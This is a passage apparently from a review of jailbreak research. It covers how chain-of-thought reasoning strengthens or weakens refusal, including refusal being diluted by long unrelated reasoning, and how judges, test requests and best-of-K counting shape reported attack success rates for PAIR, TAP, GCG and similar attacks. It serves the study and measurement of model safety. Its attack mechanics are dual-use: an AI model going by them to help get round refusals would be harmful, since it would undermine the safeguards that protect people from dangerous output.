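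Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut, to see when the outcome became settled. They used 32 prompts per model for which the outcome clearly depended on the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects on another model that had learned from the same larger model.

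GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually. OpenAI had trained it with deliberative alignment and reinforcement learning, while the DeepSeek model had been trained only to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve the same function. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

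Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the critical moment at the other end of the reasoning. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from an activation h whether the model will refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

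Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. They also retrained two small DeepSeek models on 700 safety examples, chosen because the drop was largest on them. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from about 32% to 3–5%. Training on all 40,000 available examples lowered it to 1–2.5%. Refusal seems to have been easy to restore in these models, which fits the view that they already had much of the ability.

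However, the probe may detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. Its training examples contrasted refused harmful requests with ordinary conversations, so a probe that detected only the subject matter would also have done well. A high estimate halfway through the reasoning could then mean that the model represents the subject as harmful, without being about to refuse. The effect of switching off the heads shows that they matter, but it doesn't show what the probe detects.

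The two accounts can both be right, though they seem to conflict, especially since both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Cutting off the reasoning shows when the outcome becomes predictable, while a probe shows when an internal signal changes. An opening sentence could make a drop in that signal likely long before the drop happens at the end of the reasoning. Neither study made both measurements on the same prompts.

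*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) suggests another way reasoning could interfere with refusal. When thinking is turned off, some attention heads focus on the empty space where the reasoning would have been, and interventions on those heads indicate that they support refusal. The model's attention starts elsewhere when thinking is turned on, so some refusal behaviour may depend on a format that disappears when the model reasons.

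### Refusal during long unrelated reasoning

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long reasoning about something unrelated can weaken refusal in both open and commercial reasoning models. They explain this as dilution, in which the harmful request loses influence as other text accumulates.

Most of their evidence comes from Qwen3-14B. They first checked that a refusal direction controlled its behaviour. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. The effect was stronger than in the four models Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, where removing a direction worked less reliably and also harmed general ability. How far a single direction controls refusal seems to depend on the model and the method.

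Zhao and colleagues then measured the refusal signal after 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of unrelated reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the signal weakened for harmful requests, mainly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern, so deliberative alignment does not seem to prevent the weakening.

To test the explanation, they calculated how the model divided its attention between two parts of the prompt:

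attention ratio = attention to the harmful request ÷ attention to the harmless part

The prompt stayed the same, but the ratio fell as the reasoning grew longer. In the book-club example, a chatbot that had reasoned at length about the author's use of metaphor would give less weight to the question about the ending when it began its answer. Switching off the attention heads whose ratio fell most clearly weakened the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of random heads.

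These results support dilution as part of the cause, but the evidence has gaps. The attention measurements cover only 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, far short of the longest reasoning tested. The test on the attention heads measured the refusal signal, not whether the model gave more harmful answers. The paper also gives the number of heads as 60 in one place and 6 in another, so it is unclear how concentrated the effect is.

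Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that, at nearly every level of requested thinking, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was unusually long for that level. They attribute this to unproductive loops, although difficult cases might cause both the long reasoning and the failures. They also describe prompts that make the model more vulnerable by getting it to think less. This attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and developers can watch for it by flagging unusually short reasoning.

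### Safety reminders during reasoning

If refusal weakens during reasoning, a developer might restore it there. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) first examined 87 responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to harmful requests. Paragraphs that questioned whether the request was safe made up 15% of the reasoning behind safe answers, but 4% of that behind unsafe ones. The model usually wrote these paragraphs when the uncertainty in its next-token predictions was relatively low.

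Their method, SafeRemind, adds such a question when the model doesn't write one. At each line break in the reasoning, a program calculates the model's uncertainty about the next token,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. A low H suggests that the model has committed itself to a line of thought. The first time H falls below 0.5, the program inserts a fixed reminder that asks whether the request is harmful and lists the kinds of content to refuse. The model then continues reasoning. The method requires control over how the model generates text, but no retraining.

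Kim and colleagues tested it with prompts from PAIR on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench.

| | Answers judged safe | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, no reminder | 53% | 52% |
| PAIR, no reminder | 68% | 13% |
| Plain requests, with reminder | 90% | 82% |
| PAIR, with reminder | 91% | 47% |

The reminder raised the share of safe answers under PAIR by 23 points, too much to be chance. But PAIR was a weak attack here. Without the reminder, it reduced refusals from 52% to 13% but produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests did. Many of its prompts had probably drifted from the original request, as Mehrotra and colleagues saw happen with PAIR's attacker, so the model could answer them harmlessly.

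The attacker also wrote all its prompts against the model without the reminder. The test shows that the reminder helps against prompts found beforehand, but not how the model would do if PAIR could revise its prompts in response to the new refusals. The refusal figures are uncertain too, because Kim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Yang and colleagues tried that approach on a similar model and found that it detected only 36% of the refusals that human readers had identified.

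The added safety came with more refusals of harmless requests that merely sound risky, which rose from 4.4% to 19.2% by the same phrase count. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 86.2%. Inserting the reminder into every chain, regardless of the model's uncertainty, made all answers to the plain harmful requests safe, but it also raised refusals of the harmless ones to 31.6% and lowered mathematics accuracy to 79.6%.

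### Whether the two claims conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring how long the model reasons and ignoring what it reasons about. In the experiments where longer thinking helped most, the model had a clear rule and used the extra time to apply it. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the extra reasoning was about an unrelated subject. Reasoning of the same length can therefore have opposite effects on refusal, depending on its content.

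Much of the internal evidence comes from small DeepSeek models that learned to reason by imitation and have no documented safety training of their own. A refusal that depends on one opening sentence may be peculiar to models like these. The weakening over long reasoning is harder to attribute to their training, since it also appears in GPT-OSS-20B and in commercial models with extensive safety training.

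Longer reasoning therefore does not always make a model safer, but reasoning is not simply a liability either. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the original reasoning made a refusal harder to reverse.

It is still unknown how often attacks like PAIR and TAP find prompts that distract the target's reasoning from the request. Zaremba and colleagues saw their automated attacker find such prompts in some cases without being told to look for them. A direct test would run the same search against one model at several lengths of thinking, using only requests that the model's rules plainly forbid. Outside researchers could run this test on a commercial model that lets users set the amount of thinking. They could not examine the mechanism in the same way, because they cannot see the model's activations and companies do not release the unaltered reasoning of such models.

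## How a response is judged a success

Every success rate depends on a judge, and judges use different criteria. In the tests of safety reminders, PAIR's prompts greatly reduced refusals without producing more unsafe answers. The attack would have counted as a success under a judge that checked only for refusals, but not under one that checked for harmful content.

### Four meanings of success

A judge may check for any of four things, listed here from the least to the most demanding:

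- **No refusal.** The response does not decline the request.
- **An on-topic answer.** It addresses what the attacker wanted.
- **A specific and convincing answer.** It gives details that look right.
- **Real help.** The details are correct and complete enough to use.

The table applies them to five replies that the book-club chatbot might give to someone who wants the novel's ending.

| Reply | No refusal | On topic | Specific and convincing | Real help |
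|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates a foreign-language question into English without answering it | yes | no | no | no |
| Describes the mood of the last chapter | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gives an invented ending in confident detail | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tells the true ending inside a short story | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives a spoiler warning, then the true ending | yes | yes | yes | yes |

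A judge must know the novel to tell the true ending from the invented one. The last two replies both reveal the ending, but a judge that relies on style may mistake a story for an evasion or a warning for a refusal.

The right definition of success depends on the kind of harm. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe success in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* as a range from non-refusal to complete, working help. They focus on working help because false instructions are of little use to an attacker. But they accept that for some requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, any answer other than a refusal is a failure of the model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassing text may itself be harmful, whether or not it is accurate.

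*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) defines success by the model's willingness to comply. Human readers rated responses from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted everything from 3 up as harmful. Answers with disclaimers or a fictional frame score 3 or 4, and false answers can count too. The invented ending is a success by this definition but not by Wu and colleagues' stricter one. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates such cases by sorting responses into refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful.

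Even how a study separates refusals from evasions can change its results. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), some responses answered the opposite of the request, such as giving advice on protecting card data when the prompt asked how to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points but hardly changed the share of compliant answers. Models trained to give safe completions may produce many such responses.

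### Keyword matching

The simplest judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, does not begin with an error or blocking message from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The rule is free and always produces the same result for the same text, so the researchers could apply it to about 215,000 responses.

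However, it only checks whether a reply contains a listed refusal phrase. It would accept all of the first three book-club replies, and it could reject the true ending if the spoiler warning contained one of those phrases.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword judge and GPT-4 with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. The keyword judge agreed with the experts on 62% of the responses and GPT-4 on 92%. Both missed 13.2% of the real jailbreaks, but the keyword judge counted 53.2% of the failures as jailbreaks, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. These percentages are consistent with 38 jailbreaks and 62 failures, which would give a success rate of 66% according to the keyword judge, 36% according to GPT-4 and 38% according to the experts.

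### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate successes from failures. HarmBench's classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response as input and outputs yes or no. Researchers can run such a classifier on their own computers, and its results don't change when a company updates a commercial model.

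Classifiers trained on different examples can disagree widely. *Escaping Alignment* reports that, of 12 million responses from one small Qwen model, HarmBench's classifier labelled 0.3% unsafe and a Granite classifier 4.4%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer safety models gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two targets. Neither comparison shows which classifier is closer to human judgement, but researchers who switched classifiers halfway through a study could mistake the resulting change in success rate for an improvement in the attack.

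### Rubrics and the StrongREJECT score

A rubric-based judge is a general-purpose model that follows written scoring instructions. The original PAIR and TAP tests used judges of this kind and counted only a 10 out of 10 as a success. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh count a rating of 7 or more from their own main judge, so an 8 would be a success in their study but not in the original tests.

StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has the judge answer three questions. Did the model refuse (r = 1) or not (r = 0)? How specific was the response, from 1 to 5 (s)? How convincing was it, from 1 to 5 (c)? The method converts s and c to scales from 0 to 1, averages them, and sets the result to zero after a refusal:

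score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Suppose the book-club chatbot describes the last chapter in detail but leaves out one character's fate. If the judge gives it s = 4 and c = 5, the score is (1 − 0) × (4 + 5 − 2) / 8 = 0.875. A vague, unconvincing reply with s = 1 and c = 1 scores 0, the same as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so a reply rated 3 on both scales, which scores exactly 0.5, does not count.

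Under the rubric, disclaimers lower the score only in creative writing, so the spoiler warning would make no difference. A response without any specific help counts as a refusal. But the judge is supposed to choose the higher rating when in doubt, and a response can be convincing without being correct, so a confident, invented ending could get full marks.

Wu and colleagues tested this weakness on 154 responses in which models gave a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. The StrongREJECT rubric accepted 95.5% of them, a plain model judge 57.8%, and the researchers' own method, SEAV, 42.2%. SEAV splits a response into steps, checks each one with a web search, and then checks whether the steps would work in that order. Nobody checked that every response was false, so some acceptances may have been correct.

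Another test reordered the steps in harmless how-to instructions so that the instructions would not work. This changed StrongREJECT's verdict on 1.5% of the instructions it had accepted in their original order, and SEAV's verdict on 61.0% of those it had accepted.

SEAV rejected 26 of 51, 15 of 68 and 17 of 49 responses that three existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, but none of 77 from a fourth. These disagreements don't prove that the benchmarks were wrong. SEAV needs about eight model calls and five searches per response, and it can still accept steps too vague to follow. On 262 ordinary responses with human labels, its accuracy was 91.6%, about the same as StrongREJECT's 92.0%.

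False or useless answers matter because an attack can make a model's answers worse as well as remove its refusals. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The models answered, but their accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that reduced refusals most tended to produce worse answers. They name PAIR as one of the few effective jailbreaks, so its readable prompts may damage answers less than encodings or obscure languages do.

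### PAIR's comparison of six judges

To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 responses to AdvBench requests and took the majority verdict. The experts agreed with each other 95% of the time. In the table, a false positive is a failed attack that the judge labeled a jailbreak, and a miss is a jailbreak that it labeled a failure. The percentages are consistent with 43 jailbreaks and 57 failures, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

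| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | Misses | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 25% |
| GCG's keyword rule | 80% | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% | 13% |
| Trojan-detection competition classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 27% |

Depending on the judge, the success rate for the same 100 responses ranged from 13% to 49%, compared with 43% by the experts' labels. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, because they wanted reproducible results and considered avoiding false positives more important than finding every jailbreak. They describe its false positive rate as the lowest, although BERT's was lower and GPT-4 Turbo's was the same.

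The evidence for Llama Guard's advantage is also weak, because it rests on a small difference in false positives, four against GPT-4's nine. When Llama Guard misses a jailbreak, PAIR's search continues and may find another, so the misses do not mean that PAIR's published success rates are about half the true ones.

A judge's error rates also depend on the responses it assesses. The same version of GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 16% here and 4.8% in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. With about 60 failed attacks in each test, part of that gap could be chance, but neither rate is safe to assume for a new attack or target.

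### Reliability of newer judges

Later comparisons favor structured judges over keyword rules. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching overrated responses by 0.484 and PAIR's rubric by 0.152, while StrongREJECT's rubric and HarmBench's classifier were each within about 0.01 of the human ratings. Keyword matching's ranking of the jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while the ranking from StrongREJECT's rubric had a correlation of 0.85.

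*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer judges on 400 human-labelled responses. StrongREJECT's rubric was 89.5% accurate and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate at 92.3%. It also came first on a second set of 330 responses, a more convincing result because JADES's developers had built the first set.

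*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much less favourable results. Its human readers rated 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks, including PAIR. On a balanced selection of these responses, four judges did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on direct requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% accurate on those to a larger Gemma model.

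Much of the difference from Mu's results comes from how the researchers chose the responses. They labelled only those that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier had already accepted, which removed most plain refusals and left the harder cases. The near-chance accuracy therefore does not describe how judges perform on all responses. It is still a serious problem for success rates, because studies count the responses that a judge accepts. Human readers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) as harmful.

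Bin Safi found that small models acting as judges undercounted compliant responses. Eight judges sorted the same 900 responses from a Qwen model into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish, and the share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three judges with 8 or 9 billion parameters labelled most of the compliant responses as evasion.

The small Llama and Gemma judges did especially badly on fictional answers. Both missed all 26 answers within fictional frames that the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled compliant. A developer relying on either judge could conclude that fiction does not work as an attack. The reference judge may itself be too strict, since it put overall compliance at 16.5% on a sample where human readers put it at 27.1%.

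High overall agreement can hide this problem. On 900 responses from a Gemma model, the small Llama judge labeled none compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time because most responses were clear refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label, which takes no extra effort and would have shown that this judge never used the compliant label.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that model judges were fairly stable under small changes on safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, and less stable on a persuasion benchmark scored from 1 to 6. Stability does not guarantee accuracy, however, since a judge that always mistakes fiction for evasion would also be stable.

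Using several judges may help if their mistakes differ, because the others can outvote one model's error. A panel can't correct errors that all its members share. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies classify the response as harmful. The same researchers had previously used three judges, but one approved 99% to 100% of the cases it was given, so its vote added almost nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all its judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the human readers.

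### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a comparison of attacks. In October 2026 they tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the responses using keywords, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table averages results across the three target models, giving 150 cases per attack.

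| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
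| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the responses back into English. It ranked first when success was measured by keywords and last when it was measured by the StrongREJECT-style judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request, without refusing or answering it.

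PAIR's success rate across the three targets ranged from 88% to 96% when scored by keywords, but from 8% to 34% when scored by the StrongREJECT-style judge. Its rank fell from second to sixth. This was a small version of PAIR, so the figures are weak evidence about a full search. But by the StrongREJECT-style judge's standard, most of the responses that keyword matching counted as successes were not specific, convincing answers.

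Keyword matching was sometimes stricter than the StrongREJECT-style judge. For persuasive prompts against Vicuna, it counted 92% of requests as successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 100%. So for at least four of the 50 requests, every response contained a listed refusal phrase, but the other judge scored at least one of those responses above 0.5. Disclaimers are a likely reason, since they can contain refusal phrases without withholding the answer.

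The classifier's zero for DeepInception could mean it doesn't recognise harmful content in fiction, or it applies a different standard. Nguyen and colleagues did not label the responses by hand, so the study can't show which judge was most accurate. Qwen3-30B also guided PAIR's search, which may have favoured PAIR when the same model gave the final scores. The three procedures did not always assess the same response, because a separate model chose which one the classifier would see. The differences in the table therefore reflect the judges' standards, their errors and the choice of response.

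### From judge errors to a measured rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can calculate how far they shift a success rate. Let α be the true share of responses that succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it accepts.

Out of N responses, α × N are real successes, and the judge accepts TPR × α × N of them. The other (1 − α) × N are failures, and it accepts FPR × (1 − α) × N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

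expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The table gives counts, per 100 responses, that produce this result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
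| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Successes the judge accepts | 45 | 38 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 15 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 45 + 35 = 80 | 38 + 42 = 80 |
| Measured success rate | 60% | 46% |

The judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on system A, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 on system B. It makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are false positives on A and misses on B. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

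In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks, for instance when one attack produces garbled text that a judge tends to count as a success.

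False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With GPT-4's error rates from the PAIR comparison, a target that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured rate of 16%. If its true rate were 4%, the measured rate would be

0.93 × 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.96 ≈ 0.19

so about four in five of the reported successes would be false. These figures assume one response per request, and a search that makes many attempts gives the judge many more chances to accept a failure.

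Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This only works if someone has measured the judge's true and false positive rates on responses from the same attack and target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that human readers confirm. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false positives but does not add back the successes the judge missed, so it can make an attack look weaker than it is.

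### Test requests that are not harmful

Even a perfect judge would give a misleading success rate if the test requests were harmless. If a test of the book-club chatbot included a question about who wrote the novel, the chatbot would answer it. The judge could correctly report an on-topic, accurate answer even though the chatbot had not broken its rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published set of 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even without an attack, the success rate was 31% on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it reached 80% to 94%. One request in the adult-content category was for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. The original study had cited a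 success rate above 80% in that category as evidence that jailbreaks could overcome an explicit ban.

Other requests are poor tests because they have no usable answer or repeat each other. Souly and colleagues cite a question in one set that asks whether the user has cancer but describes no symptoms. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for the same kind of weapon instructions, so a model's weakness on that subject counts 24 times.

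StrongREJECT uses 313 distinct requests that models at the time refused and whose answers a person with internet access could write within an hour. The second requirement makes responses easier to check, but it also excludes requests that need rare expertise, where a capable model might give an attacker the most additional help.

Bin Safi used only requests that the target had refused when asked directly. Even among these requests, the source seemed to matter. According to the same judge, attacks avoided a refusal on 58.1% of prompts built from the MaliciousInstruct set and 42.8% of those built from AdvBench. Adjusting for the kinds of harm in each set reduced the gap from 15.3 to 11.4 percentage points, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

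## How an attack success rate is counted and compared

Even with an accurate judge and well-chosen requests, a success rate is easy to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the term misleading because it suggests the share of attempts that worked, while most studies report the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. Suppose someone puts ten questions about the novel's ending to the book-club chatbot and tries 20 prompts for each. If six of the 200 prompts work, each on a different question, the success rate is 60% by question and 3% by prompt. The 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported is a rate by request.

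### At least one success in K attempts

A *best-of-K rate* counts a request as a success if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The table shows how quickly this grows when p is only 1%. A full PAIR search has 90 attempts.

| Attempts (K) | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 400 |
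|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success, p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 60% | 98% |

Success rates of 1% at K = 1 and 98% at K = 400 can both be correct for the same attack, because K is the number of attempts and only one has to succeed. The individual attempts are no better at K = 400. When one answer is enough to do damage, a developer needs the rate at the number of attempts a determined attacker could make.

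### False successes

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If the judge's false positive rate is f and its mistakes are independent, a search of K failed attempts has a probability of 1 − (1 − f)^K of being reported as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this probability is 39.5% for f = 1% and 50 attempts, so an attack could have a reported success rate of about 40% even if the target refused every time.

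Real judges make more mistakes than that. JADES, the most accurate of the six that Mu compared, marked 5.8% of the failures in one set of responses as successes, and 3.9% in another. By the formula, those rates would produce at least one false success in 50 attempts on 95% and 86% of requests, respectively.

The true inflation is probably smaller, because a judge's mistakes are not independent. A judge seldom accepts a plain refusal and tends to repeat a mistake on similar responses, so false successes are concentrated on certain requests. But a search also selects for mistakes. PAIR and TAP stop at the first response the judge accepts, and they show the attacker the scores, so the attacker can drift towards prompts whose responses the judge overrates. The judge's error rate on a random sample of responses may not hold for the responses a search selects. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend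 testing the judge on the whole process, including the selection.

A second judge, not used during the search, can recheck only the final response of each search. If this judge has a false positive rate of 5% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, the recheck would cut the 39.5% to about 2%. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the real reduction would be smaller, and people still need to read some of the responses.

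### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that p is the same for every request and that no attempt affects another. Neither is true of most attacks.

If half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half can never succeed, the average is still 0.01, but 90 attempts succeed on 42% of requests instead of 60%, and the success rate can never exceed 50%. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, Best-of-N attacks on a defended version of Llama 2 7B succeeded on 40.7% of requests within 1,200 attempts and 58.0% within 7,200. If every request had the same p, the first figure would imply 1 − (1 − 0.407)^6, or 96%, for the second.

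Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let each request have its own p. They assume that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters α and β that set its shape. For large K this gives

best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − c × K^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly. To predict the result of a long search from a short one, they measure the rate after n attempts, estimate α from the number of successes on each request, and calculate

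predicted rate at K = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / K)^α

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the failure rate falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −α, with α = 0.4. The predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the predicted rate would be almost 100%.

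On 159 HarmBench requests, predictions of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A common alternative estimates p separately for each request and puts it into the simple formula. Its average error was 12.04 points, because it treats a request that has not succeeded in 100 attempts as one that never will. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, this alternative predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 93%.

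Which of two attacks ranks higher can also depend on K, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, those random text changes did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that is appended to the request. They did better by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A tester who could make many attempts would have chosen the weaker attack if they had seen only single-attempt results.

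Feng and colleagues still assume that attempts on the same request don't influence each other. This assumption suits Best-of-N, but in PAIR and TAP a failed attempt changes the next prompt. The probability of success can rise as the attacker learns from refusals, or fall as its prompts drift away from the request. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against the newer Fable 5.1, and by the third step new successes had become much rarer. Researchers can't reliably extrapolate an adaptive attack's success rate from its first round, so they have to measure how it grows with the number of queries. The formula is still useful as a benchmark for what repetition alone would achieve.

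### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately, which depends on suitable requests and on a judge whose errors don't favour one side of the comparison. Using the same judge and requests throughout is not enough to meet either condition.

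They liken a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Their main example is a published comparison of GCG and Generation Exploitation on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. It tried 49 settings eight times each, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392 responses. GCG had one response, generated with the final version of its added string. The reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and the original study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

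With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is better. GCG's search had gone through 500 added strings for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that sampling one response to each of 392 of those strings would have been a fairer comparison.

They also reran part of the study, drawing 49 responses from Llama 2 13B at every setting. The one-response rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, but for others it rose from almost zero to slightly more, which is enough to produce a success somewhere in 49 tries. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from drawing repeated responses.

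Resending the same request was a strong attack by this measure. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one 50 times, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

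The 83% is a poor estimate of how vulnerable Llama 2 is. It was measured on the requests that included tips on using dating apps, which a model has no reason to refuse. Text generated at such a high temperature is also often garbled, which can mislead a judge, and the two studies used different judges. These problems strengthen the case for measuring the baseline with the same judge and the same number of attempts as the attack.

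When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unchanged request 100 times, they used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. The success rate was 50% according to the StrongREJECT-style judge, 80% according to the trained classifier, and 100% according to keyword matching. One of the researchers also read the responses and, by a personal standard, put the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to account for the rise from zero to nearly half, and lenient judging for the remaining rise to 100%.

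The same study shows how the response budget can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. When both could draw five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

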